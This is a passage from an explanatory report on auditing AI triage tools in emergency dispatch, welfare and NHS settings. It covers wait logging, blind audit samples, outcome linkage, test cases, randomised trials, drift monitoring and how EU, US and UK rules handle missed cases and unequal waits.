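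Staff also need to be able to override the AI without being punished. Allegheny requires a supervisor's approval to close a high-risk report but not to open a low-risk one, which makes under-triage easier to correct than over-triage. Seattle lets dispatchers ignore prompts without penalty. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a 2025 survey at nine emergency departments in Shanghai, linked nurses' willingness to use AI triage to how safe they felt speaking up at work. It measured only intentions, so it can't show whether nurses who feel safer correct more mistakes.

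Recording a short reason for each override could help with faults like Allegheny's. If dozens of screeners had noted that the score didn't match the family's history, someone might have found the broken database queries much sooner. The note should take only seconds to write, because a long form would discourage overrides. The log would still contain nothing about cases that nobody opened.

Finally, someone on duty should have the authority to stop diverting cases when the diverted ones wait too long. Seattle couldn't have used such a rule, because it wasn't tracking those waits. The main difficulty is that the original queue may be overloaded too. In the earlier example of diversion, stopping would raise the average wait from 43 minutes back to 90. Cai and Zychlinski find a similar trade-off when they add waiting limits to their model. The limits move radiologists to the neglected queue,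 which somewhat worsens service in the other, and no schedule can meet limits that are too strict. The person who can stop diversion therefore also needs to be able to call in more staff, or at least to choose which diverted cases come back first.

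## Which audits find missed cases and unequal waits?

Reviewers can catch some of the AI's mistakes one at a time, but nobody on a single shift can see that one group waits longer than another, or that the tool keeps closing a certain kind of urgent case. Finding these patterns requires an audit, a planned check of many cases together. The simplest audits need little more than timestamps.

### Logging every wait

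A useful log records when each case arrived, what priority the AI gave it, whether a reviewer overrode it, when a person first dealt with the case, and what that person found. The service can then report each group's median wait and its longest waits, such as the wait that one case in twenty exceeds. The log has to include diverted cases, which Seattle doesn't track, and people who gave up waiting.

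Those exclusions make a large difference on the US Social Security Administration (SSA) phone line. In 2025 the agency's Office of the Inspector General (OIG) examined how it measures waits and found, in *SSA's Telephone Metrics*, that it counts anyone who accepts an initial offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. The radio station KFGO reports that these callers waited an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes, and that people who stayed on hold waited 59 minutes. The agency's own average was 15.9 minutes.

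If those three figures cover the same calls, about 73% of callers took a callback and the actual average wait was about 97 minutes, six times the official figure. This average excludes about 25 million calls that ended without service because the caller hung up, all the lines were busy or the callback failed. The agency had also stopped publishing callback waits that summer, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

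A complete log can still hide unfairness if the service compares the wrong cases. A manager might reasonably check that flagged patients wait equally long in every group, and that unflagged patients do too. But they always will, because the queue treats all flagged cases alike. The bias is in who gets flagged. These are the average waits in the earlier example, where the AI catches 90% of group A's urgent cases and 60% of group B's, and one case in ten is urgent in both groups:

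| Cases compared | Group A (minutes) | Group B (minutes) | Gap (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged cases | 10.6 | 10.6 | 0 |
| Unflagged cases | 106.3 | 106.3 | 0 |
| All cases | 89.0 | 91.9 | 2.9 |
| Cases that turned out to be urgent | 20.2 | 48.9 | 28.7 |

Only the last row shows the problem, so the auditor has to sort cases by an urgency that someone assessed later without relying on the AI's score. For ambulance calls, the auditor could use the patient's vital signs when the crew arrives. However, a patient who waited two hours may have got worse during the wait, and would then count as urgent even though the original call wasn't. Where possible, the auditor should also judge what the service could have known at the start.

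### Sampling the cases nobody opened

Someone has to look into a case before its true urgency can be logged. If a reviewer eventually sees every case, as radiologists do when AI only reorders their scans, routine work provides this information without extra reviews. If the AI diverts or closes cases, the service needs an *audit sample*, which is a random sample of cases, including unflagged and diverted ones, that someone judges again independently of the AI.

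How many cases does that take? In group A, 1,000 cases include 100 urgent ones, of which the AI misses 10. With a specificity of 0.9, it also leaves 810 non-urgent cases unflagged, so 10 of the 820 unflagged cases are urgent, or 1.2%. In group B it misses 40, so the share is 40 out of 850, or 4.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs a sample of about

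n = 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)².

Here that comes to about 370 cases per group. At 10 minutes each, the 740 reviews take about 120 hours, or three weeks' work for one person. The auditor would expect to find four or five missed cases in group A and 17 in group B. Most of these reviews can wait for quiet periods, so they needn't delay live cases much, although a missed patient benefits from an earlier review.

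Smaller gaps and rarer emergencies take many more reviews to detect. If the AI caught 80% of group B's urgent cases instead of 60%, detecting the gap would take nearly 2,000 reviews per group. If the original gap stayed the same but only one case in a hundred were urgent, it would take about 3,900.

A small sample that finds no misses is therefore weak evidence of safety. If the true rate of misses is p, the chance of finding none in n cases is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 3. So after finding no misses in n cases, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 3/n. For 370 cases, the limit is 0.8%, which in this example means the tool catches at least 93% of urgent cases. For 50 cases, the limit is 6%, and a tool with that rate would miss half of the urgent cases.

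An auditor can save time by drawing more cases from just below the threshold, where misses are most common, and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling. An auditor can also start with a pilot and use its results to decide where to look next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) tested this on LinkedIn records that an AI had labelled for research. A pilot of 350 records found 62 misses and 8 false positives, so the second round of checks went to unflagged records. But in a synthetic test where false positives were the main problem, a pilot of 400 records pointed to both flagged and unflagged records, and it took a pilot of 1,500 to identify flagged records as the ones to check.

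The auditor also needs fresh cases, because the AI will look better than it really is on any cases the service used to set its threshold. To avoid this, *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses three separate sets of labelled patients, one to estimate how common the condition is, one to set the thresholds and one to test the result.

### An audit sample in the British benefits system

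Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses audit samples on a live system. Its model scores requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed the benefit Universal Credit, and sends high-risk requests to staff, who approve or decline them. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff also get a random sample of low-risk requests. They don't see the score and aren't told that the model sent the case. This blinding helps because a reviewer who knows that the AI cleared a request is more likely to clear it too.

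DWP reports that requests flagged by the model were 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a random sample. It made the sample by combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half of the sample were high-risk requests, the ratio could not exceed 2, so DWP presumably either reweighted the sample or drew the same fraction of all high-risk requests as of all low-risk ones.

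If the sample does represent all requests, the model's sensitivity is 2.9 times its flag rate, so a model that flagged 5% of requests would catch about 15% of the fraudulent ones. DWP gives neither the sensitivity nor the flag rate, although it has the data to estimate both. Over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged, saving less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The department estimates that between zero and £60 million of fraud and error remained in 2024–25. It has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the amount precisely, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). The model could therefore be missing anywhere from very little of the fraud to most of it.

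The results by group cover only flagged requests:

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of being flagged | Likelihood that the flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |

People aged 55 to 65 were therefore at least 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have a legitimate request held up, and non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals. DWP promised to retrain the model but saw "minimal concerns", partly because flagged requests that staff approved were delayed by a median of one day. Some people could still have faced long delays, and DWP didn't break the median down by group.

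DWP could check only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional questions about the others. Asking more people could help, but those with the most reason to fear discrimination may be the least willing to answer.

### Cancers that the AI had cleared

A skin cancer tool in the NHS diverts patients on a much larger scale. The Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy (DERM), made by Skin Analytics, examines photographs of suspicious moles and other lesions. It can discharge patients from the urgent cancer pathway if it labels their lesions benign. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers the tool's first three months at a hospital department in north-west England, where dermatologists checked every discharge the AI proposed.

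The reviewers checked 311 AI decisions, agreed to discharge in 231 cases and called patients in for the other 80. Four lesions that the AI had judged benign were cancer. That is 1.3% of the decisions, or one cancer for about every 78 reviews, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 3.3%. Three of the four were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread.

This kind of second read can't find a cancer that the dermatologist also misses, since the 231 discharged patients had no biopsy. The share of decisions that dermatologists overturn also doesn't show how often the AI is wrong. The committee at NICE, which assesses treatments and devices for the NHS, heard that second readers at two other hospital trusts overturned 40–50% of the AI's discharges. The share was 26% in the north-west, where most of the patients whose discharges were overturned didn't have cancer. The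 difference may have more to do with how cautious the reviewers were than with how often the AI was wrong.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* suggests that hospitals start with a second read and drop it once they have confidence in how they are using the tool. Skin Analytics' *NHS England South East roll out AI skin cancer checks* (2026) reports that a regional rollout began in south-east England in October 2026, and calls it the largest use of autonomous medical AI in NHS history. Dropping the second read saves dermatologists' time but ends the routine check on discharged patients. A hospital could keep checking one discharge in ten at random. With a miss rate like the one in the north-west, it would find a missed cancer about every 780 discharges, which is enough to notice over time if the rate rose sharply.

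NHS England recommends keeping the second read for all patients with black or brown skin during a three-year evaluation. The company's recent data showed no missed cancers in these patients, but the NICE committee thought the numbers were too small to rely on. A tool that catches all of the first ten cancers in a group could still miss a quarter of the group's cancers in the long run.

### Following people afterwards

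Linking triage decisions to later deaths, hospital admissions, diagnoses and repeat calls can reveal cases that both the AI and the reviewer missed. In the NHS lung cancer trial, Woznitza and colleagues had experts review more than 26,000 X-rays on which the AI and the radiology report disagreed. That review could not have found 33 of the trial's 558 cancers, because the AI and the report had both classed those patients' X-rays as normal. These cancers took a median of 177 days to diagnose, and the researchers learned of them only by following every patient.

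Once the records are linked, this audit takes almost no reviewer time. Spangler, Hermansson and colleagues (2019) combined dispatch and ambulance records from a Swedish region with hospital admissions, critical care and deaths within two days in *A validation of machine learning-based risk scores in the prehospital setting*. A similar link could show how often people call 911 again within a day of being transferred to a nurse line, and would have flagged Pamela Hogan's case in Seattle by the next morning.

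The records have gaps. The company's NHS data on DERM cover 85,955 lesions, but NICE found that only 27,747 had been assessed by a recent version of the tool and had a final outcome that could be used to calculate sensitivity. A local evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, a research partnership in south-east England, had limited data on the impact of missed cancers. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) suggests using the national cancer registry, which could reveal cancers later diagnosed at another hospital.

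An audit can miss inequality between groups if its records are less complete for one group than for another. In the example with two groups, 1.2% of group A's unflagged cases and 4.7% of group B's are urgent. If the records include 90% of the resulting hospital admissions in group A but only 30% in group B, perhaps because people in group B move more often or use other hospitals, the shares would appear to be 1.1% and 1.4%.

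Outcomes also depend on treatment. A patient who recovers after fast care may look as though they were never urgent. Some outcomes are known too late to protect current patients. An audit based on deaths within two years is little use for evaluating software that a hospital installed last month.

### Test cases with known answers

Test cases give results within hours, so a service can run them before launch and again after every update. Clinicians write cases whose right priority they agree on, and the auditor counts how many the AI gets wrong.

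Medical Brief describes a test of ChatGPT Health, an OpenAI consumer tool, that Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published in February 2026, a month after the tool's launch. They wrote 60 cases and varied the circumstances in 16 ways, for 960 answers. The tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, including by advising some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to get an evaluation within a day or two. It also tended to recommend less urgent care when a case mentioned family or friends playing down the symptoms, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies*.

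That result doesn't mean the tool misses half of real emergencies, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and real patients describe their symptoms less clearly but can answer follow-up questions. Test cases are better for showing which kinds of case a tool gets wrong and whether an update has helped. The auditor should keep some of them secret, since a developer who knows the cases can train the tool to pass them.

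Changed-attribute tests, described earlier for emergency departments, are just as easy to repeat, but they need to cover the whole system that staff use. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 teams of AI models, built by arranging five models in four ways. Researchers gave the teams emergency cases that differed only in the patient's stated race. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams triaged the versions with Black patients as more urgent overall, and in the other three there was no difference. The researchers' main point is that such a team can treat patients differently even when its members pass the usual checks on accuracy and group averages.

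### Trying the tool before relying on it

In *silent running*, the AI scores real cases but nobody sees the scores. An NHS hospital trust did this with software for prioritising chest X-rays, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. Because staff work as usual, a bad score harms no one and the AI can't influence the findings that the auditor compares it with. The service can also feed the scores and real arrival times into a simulated queue to estimate how long each group would have waited.

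Silent trials can't show how staff will respond to the scores. In Copenhagen, software outperformed dispatchers on recorded calls but made little difference to their performance on live ones. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that silent trials still have no standard methods, so results from different hospitals may not be comparable.

A randomised trial can measure the effect on staff. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, report one from two Swedish dispatch centres. It covered situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting and an ambulance became free. The software scored everyone, but the dispatcher saw which patient scored highest in only a random half of the situations. The researchers then used the vital signs that ambulance crews recorded to check whether the sickest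 patient had gone first:

| | Scores hidden | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|
| Sickest patient got the first ambulance | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| Highest-scoring patient got the first ambulance | 54.0% | 80.9% |
| Median wait, patients sent the first ambulance | 32 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Median wait, all patients | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |

Without the scores, dispatchers did only slightly better than random choice, which would have been right 55.7% of the time. The second row shows that the software changed many decisions. If dispatchers had always followed it, they would have been right 72.2% of the time. The last row is what conservation of waiting predicts for a tool that only changes the order.

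The evidence for the improvement is fragile. Spangler and colleagues stopped at 1,245 situations, short of their target of 1,500, and report that rerunning the step that fills in missing data can make the result lose statistical significance. By the formula used above for audit samples, detecting the improvement they expected would have required nearly 1,400 situations in each half of the trial, so even the target was probably too low. They found no sign that the scores understated how ill patients of a particular age or sex were. But the trial excluded anyone without a valid Swedish identity number, so it didn't test how the tool treats visitors and many recent migrants.

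### Why a trial should randomise days instead of patients

Randomising individual patients can mislead in a shared queue, because moving one patient forward delays others, including those in the comparison group. Suppose that in the running example, a random half of cases go through AI triage with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and the other half wait with the unflagged cases. Non-urgent patients would wait an average of 89 minutes with AI triage and 97 without it, so the trial would suggest that triage shortens their wait. But using AI for everyone would lengthen their wait to 97 minutes, from 90 before the service had the tool.

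Switching the tool on and off for the whole queue avoids most of this. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* reports that the NHS lung cancer trial randomised by day, assigning the weekdays of each fortnight in blocks. But the median wait for an X-ray report was more than a day, so cases from AI days and ordinary days probably shared the queue. Keeping the tool on or off for longer stretches would reduce the overlap.

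A service that wants the tool at all its sites can introduce it one site at a time, in random order, and compare the early sites with those still waiting. In its plan for the skin cancer tool, NICE instead suggests comparing sites that have the tool with sites that don't, or comparing the same site before and after it gets the tool. These designs are easier to arrange, but NICE acknowledges that sites that choose the tool may differ from the rest in other ways.

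Once a tool is running, auditors can estimate the effect of delay without a trial by comparing cases just above and just below the threshold. Suppose the AI flags scores of 60 and above. A case that scores 59 is almost the same as one that scores 60, but in the running example it waits 96 minutes longer. If the people who score 59 end up in hospital more often, the delay is probably the reason.

The same data can reveal bias in the score. If 6% of group B's cases scored 59 prove urgent and only 3% of group A's do, the score understates group B's urgency. Researchers also compared people with the same score to expose the bias in the American health algorithm that predicted spending. The method reveals little about cases far below the threshold, and it fails if staff can raise a score just enough to cross it.

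### Watching for changes after launch

A tool that passed every test at launch can get worse when a database changes, a new illness spreads or staff start recording symptoms differently. A service can watch for this by checking the flag rate, override rate and workload every week, at almost no cost.

The running example has about 900 cases a week and a flag rate of 17%. Chance would rarely take a week's rate below 13% or above 21%, so a rate outside that range is a reason to check the software. A fault that affects only one group is harder to detect. If group B made up a third of cases and the AI's sensitivity for that group fell from 0.9 to 0.6, the group's flag rate would drop only from 18% to 15%. It would take about five weeks to distinguish that drop from chance, and the drop could also mean that fewer people in group B had urgent problems that month.

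Override rates are ambiguous too. NICE suggests that the company track how often clinicians and the skin cancer tool disagree, as a possible sign of automation bias. A falling rate could mean that the AI has improved or that clinicians have stopped checking it. Rerunning the test cases would help distinguish these explanations.

In the Swedish dispatch trial, a monitoring committee tracked how closely the scores matched patients' vital signs. The committee saw a possible decline early on, and the researchers retrained the model on newer data. They found no steady decline afterwards.

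The limits also need consequences. A service could decide before launch to stop diverting cases if the flag rate leaves its normal range for two weeks, or if an audit sample contains more than a set number of misses. The load needs a limit too, because the gap in waits between groups grows as the load rises. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models in practice.

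### Choosing an audit and an auditor

No single design finds every failure, but most failures have a fairly cheap one that will reveal them:

| Failure | Cheapest design that reveals it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Long waits of diverted cases are missing from the figures | Wait log that covers every case | Very little, since most timestamps already exist |
| One group's urgent cases wait longer, in a queue where a reviewer sees everyone | Wait log sorted by urgency established later | Recording each person's group and what the reviewer found |
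| The AI diverts or closes urgent cases | Blind audit sample | About 120 hours to compare two groups in the example |
| The AI and the reviewer miss the same cases | Linking to later outcomes | Access to other records, and a delay of months or years |
| Priority changes with race, sex or irrelevant wording | Changed-attribute test of the whole system | Computing time |
| Staff ignore good advice or follow bad advice | Hiding the advice at random | Some cases go without advice that might have helped |
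| Flagged cases delay everyone else too much | Rollout randomised by site or by blocks of days | A slower launch |
| A software fault or a change in incoming cases | Limits on flag rate, override rate and load | Someone on duty with authority to pause the tool |

There are few published results from audits of missed cases and unequal waits. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology and concluded that the findings on equity were projections from assumptions rather than observed outcomes. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) found almost no safety data broken down by patient group for AI triage in general practice, where the NHS App tool will send many patients.

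One reason may be that the organisations with the data have little to gain from publishing unfavourable results. NICE makes the skin cancer tool's company responsible for collecting and analysing the evidence. The company has the scores and the technical knowledge, but it also sells the product. NICE can withdraw its guidance if the evidence doesn't arrive, and NHS England has set up an independent group to oversee the data.

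DWP audits itself, though it told MPs that teams not running the system would oversee its fairness analyses, The Stack reports. An earlier analysis became public only after Public Law Project made a freedom of information request, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP says publishing too much could help fraudsters. That is a fair concern about the details of the model, but it's hard to see how a fraudster could use the share of missed cases in each age group.

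Giving an outside auditor confidential access avoids much of this problem. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in Britain, examined the DWP model through a site visit and unpublished data, then published its decision (IMA, 2026). The IMA also relied partly on assurances from other organisations, so its check was less independent than a new audit sample would have been.

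In a sensible division of labour, the service would keep the log, since it already holds the waits and outcomes. The vendor would supply every score and a record of every software update. An outside body would draw the audit sample, so that neither the service nor the vendor could choose the cases, and would publish error rates and waits by group. Small services could pool their samples, since a centre with few calls might take years to find 370 suitable cases in each group. Each would still need its own wait log, because their loads differ.

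The auditor also needs some power to make the service respond. Seattle did little about its technology officer's early warning of possible bias. The warning would have been much harder to ignore if the city had agreed in advance to publish the audit on a fixed date and to pause the prompts if the results were bad or missing.

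## What do laws and regulators require to be checked?

Few of the audits described so far are compulsory. Most rules on triage software ask whether the model is accurate and whether somebody has documented its risks. Some also ask about differences between groups, but none of the rules compared here explicitly requires a service to measure how long unflagged people wait:

| Rule | Missed cases | Waits of unflagged people | Differences between groups |
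|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Seller tests accuracy but chooses the measure | Not mentioned | Seller checks its data for bias |
| FDA controls on scan triage | Sensitivity tested before sale | Not mentioned | Mainly clinical and imaging subgroups |
| US memo on federal agencies' AI | Agency tests and monitors, but chooses the measure | Not mentioned | Civil-rights impacts, with no set measurement |
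| Seattle surveillance ordinance | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Equity concerns can trigger a review |
| UK device and clinical-safety rules | Hazards and serious incidents | Not mentioned | No set measurement |
| UK equality duty | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Public bodies must look for bias |

Many services have waiting-time targets, such as the NHS's four-hour standard for emergency departments. But those targets are separate from the rules on AI, and a service can exempt diverted cases from its targets, as Seattle did.

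### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies its main requirements to *high-risk* systems. Point 5(d) of its Annex III lists software that classifies emergency calls or that dispatches or prioritizes emergency services, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Seattle's 911 prompts would almost certainly count if a European city used them. Point 5(a) covers systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, which probably includes welfare checks like Amsterdam's. Tools that sort scans are usually high-risk because they are medical devices that need an outside assessment.

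The Act deals with missed cases only indirectly. Under Articles 9 and 15, the company selling the system must manage foreseeable risks to health and rights, test the system against measures it has set in advance, and declare the system's accuracy in the instructions. The Act doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to use. In the running example, a tool that never flags anyone is 90% accurate, so a hospital could read a true accuracy figure and learn nothing about how many cases the tool misses.

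The provisions on groups are stronger. Article 10 requires representative data and a check for biases, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs (the feedback loop described earlier). The instructions must also give results for particular groups "when appropriate".

A longer wait for unflagged patients is a foreseeable risk to health, so a careful seller should consider it. But the wait depends on the load, which only the service knows. Article 26 requires the service to monitor the system according to the seller's instructions, so if those don't mention waits, the service may never check them.

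Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that staff can understand its limits, override it, stop it and stay alert to automation bias. Article 12 requires automatic logs, which the service must keep for at least six months unless another law requires otherwise. Six months may be too short. In the NHS lung cancer trial, the cancers that both the AI and the radiology report missed took a median of 177 days to diagnose. A hospital that deleted its logs at six months would have lost the AI's record for nearly half of them before diagnosis.

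Before a public service first uses a high-risk triage system, it must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. Under Article 27, the assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what the service will do if something goes wrong. The assessment might well prompt someone to ask about unflagged patients, but the service writes it before it has any results of its own.

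Article 72 requires the seller to keep collecting data on the system's performance after it goes on the market. This is the Act's closest equivalent to a continuing audit, but it doesn't require anyone to re-judge a random sample of unflagged cases.

### When the EU duties start

These duties were to apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

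The delay covers the duties on risk management, data, logging and oversight, and the rights assessment. The duty to monitor systems after sale is in a different chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those are delayed too.

If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the cut-off, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This protects buyers from having to replace working software immediately, but it also gives the company a reason not to improve an old model. The 2024 Act set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities.

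The amendments add Article 4a, which lets services process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when that is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias, but explicitly creates no obligation to check for it. The article also bars other parties from accessing the data, which could be a problem for the outside auditor proposed in the previous section. An auditor who wanted to compare misses by ethnicity might have to rely on a different legal basis or have the service run the comparison.

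### What the FDA asks about time saved

Section 892.2080 of the FDA's device regulations sets the controls for scan-triage software. The software can't remove scans from the reading queue, and the usual order of care remains the default for every scan. A tool that discharged patients, as the NHS skin cancer tool does, would need a different authorisation.

To sell a device in this category, a company must show "effective triage". The regulation gives faster review of prioritised images as an example of suitable evidence. The company must also test the device's accuracy and include enough cases from important subgroups. The regulation describes these subgroups in terms of associated diseases, clinical confounders and imaging characteristics, and doesn't name race.

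Public summaries of these devices often report sensitivity, specificity and how quickly the software sends its alert. A fast alert is necessary, but its speed is a poor guide to how much time a hospital will save, which depends heavily on how busy its radiologists are.

The regulation doesn't require a check of how much longer other patients wait. The omission is reasonable for one narrow device, which delays other patients very little. It is harder to defend when a hospital uses several, because the delays add up and the FDA reviews each device separately.

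A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act required hospitals that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts, from May 2025, to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Looking for those inputs would miss a model that discriminates through a label such as "frequent visitor".

### Federal agencies and their high-impact AI

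In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. The memorandum calls AI *high-impact* when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including safety-critical functions of emergency services and assessments of patients' risk.

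Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing. The impact assessment must consider civil rights, but the memo doesn't require agencies to compare error rates or waiting times.

A March 2024 memo required agencies to check whether AI affecting people's rights produced significant disparities between demographic groups, and to reduce any disparities they found. The memo that replaced it is meant to remove barriers to adopting AI, and leaves agencies more choice over what to measure.

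Neither memo covers most of the services in the earlier sections. They would apply to a federal veterans' hospital, but not to a city's 911 centre or a county's child-protection office.

### Why Seattle's ordinance didn't catch its 911 AI

Seattle's 2017 surveillance ordinance, which might have applied, requires the city council to approve surveillance technology before a department uses it. Under the test in Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026), the technology's primary purpose must be to observe or analyse the behaviour of identifiable people, in a way reasonably likely to raise concerns about civil liberties, racial equity or social justice.

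According to The Next Web's *Seattle has been using AI to listen to every 911 medical call*, a fire department spokesperson said Corti's software isn't surveillance technology because it doesn't store call audio or identify callers. The article credits this statement to GeekWire, but GeekWire's own article doesn't include it, so the department's exact reasoning is uncertain.

If that was the reason, it is weak, because the city had already treated the department's dispatch software as surveillance technology. Garcia and Jones (2022), in *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*, audited that software, which also makes recommendations to dispatchers, under the ordinance. In spring 2026, the city also decided that the department's new drones needed a full review, even though their video "is not recorded and will not be used to identify specific individuals". The claim about storage is also hard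 to reconcile with the 2019 agreement between the city and Corti, which Beekman reports described access to 911 calls as critical for training the software.

The department could argue more convincingly that Corti's main purpose is to sort calls, not to watch people. In the same quarter, the city decided that an AI translation app wasn't surveillance technology. The department could also cite the ordinance's exemption for data that people give "knowingly and voluntarily". But callers didn't know that an AI was listening, and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out that people call 911 because they have to.

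A review would have informed the public about the software and might have raised the question of bias. It wouldn't necessarily have shown how many emergencies the software sent to the nurse line, because the ordinance is about surveillance, not triage errors.

### What Seattle has changed since

The city has mostly made plans. A month before the 911 story appeared, *Seattle’s Artificial Intelligence (AI) Vision* (City of Seattle, 2026) announced a post for an AI officer, a public register of AI tools and, over several years, an audit process modelled on European work. That process is for generative AI, so it may not cover software that classifies calls. When Beekman asked about the 911 software, the mayor's office also promised a way to reassess AI that the city had already authorised.

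The fire department said it would be open about its AI from then on, and its next Corti project went through a public assessment. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) covers a trial of software that transcribes paramedics' conversations with patients. Crews must tell patients about the software, and patients can refuse it. People who call 911 have had neither protection. But the assessment is mainly about privacy, and the department didn't name any metrics when asked which ones it would use.

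The city's broader AI rules are similarly loose about measurement. City of Seattle's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program* commits the city to evaluating AI for bias "to the extent possible". Quarterly AI reports must cover use, costs, partnerships, lessons learned and staff training, but error rates aren't on the list (City of Seattle, 2026). Publishing a list of AI tools wouldn't have been enough to inform residents, either. The Urbanist named Corti among the city's AI pilots in its coverage of the 2025 AI plan, months before most residents learned that the software was listening to their calls.

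### Britain's separate sets of rules

In Britain, triage software with a medical purpose falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Makers of devices in the lowest risk class can declare their own compliance, but devices in higher classes need an outside assessment. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. But they can report an incident only if someone notices that the software contributed to the harm, which is unlikely if the patient never reached a clinician.

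NHS software must also meet two clinical-safety standards, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation using it. Both the manufacturer and the organisation must keep a hazard log and have a qualified clinician oversee the safety case. Sending an urgent patient to self-care is an obvious hazard to list, but under the standards the organisation decides how to measure that hazard and doesn't have to sample diverted patients. NICE's evidence plan for the skin cancer tool goes further than these general rules because it covers missed cancers.

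The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments and some arm's-length bodies to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The record describes the tool's purpose, data, human oversight and risks, and has a section for its performance. The standard doesn't specify which performance figures to give, so a department can complete the record without publishing how many cases the tool missed.

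In Britain, the strongest requirement to check how a tool treats different groups comes from equality law. Public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty in using live facial recognition, because the force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't excuse the force. An NHS trust or ambulance service that bought a triage tool without checking it for bias would seem to be in a similar position.

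In September, the NHS Race and Health Observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of* (2026) called for racial equity to be built into AI across the NHS, with patients from diverse communities involved early. It followed a national roundtable in July and came out alongside a national commission's recommendations on regulating AI in healthcare. Involving patients early could help a service decide which groups to check and find symptoms that its questions handle badly. The service would still need to measure the results, because no patient can see whether the tool misses urgent cases more often in one group than in another.

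### Are lighter duties justified?

The European Union says it delayed the rules because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready, which made compliance costlier than expected. These are fair reasons to postpone a formal assessment that depends on a missing standard, but a hospital can record how long its patients wait without one. The EU also replaced a planned compulsory template for monitoring after sale with a voluntary one, so that companies could fit the monitoring to their own organisation. More than a hundred civil-society groups opposed the wider package of changes as a retreat on rights, and the delay leaves people without the postponed protections for another 16 months.

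Developers and services often argue that a person makes the decision, as Corti and the Seattle Fire Department both do about the 911 prompts. The law sometimes accepts a version of this argument. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those doing a narrow preparatory task, although the company must document its reasoning and register the system. The American memo's phrase "principal basis" allows a similar argument.

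Evidence from working services should make regulators wary of that argument. Seattle's dispatchers transferred more callers once the prompts began, and dispatchers in the Swedish trial changed many of their decisions when they could see the scores. Jevan Hutson, who directs a technology law clinic at the University of Washington, told Beekman that he isn't categorically against AI on 911 calls, but that "the governance is not matching the stakes".

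A better argument for lighter duties is that human triage usually isn't subject to these checks. If a county has to audit its software but not its screeners, it may drop the software and go back to decisions that nobody measures. Amsterdam did roughly this when it returned to caseworkers whose bias it had found but not corrected.

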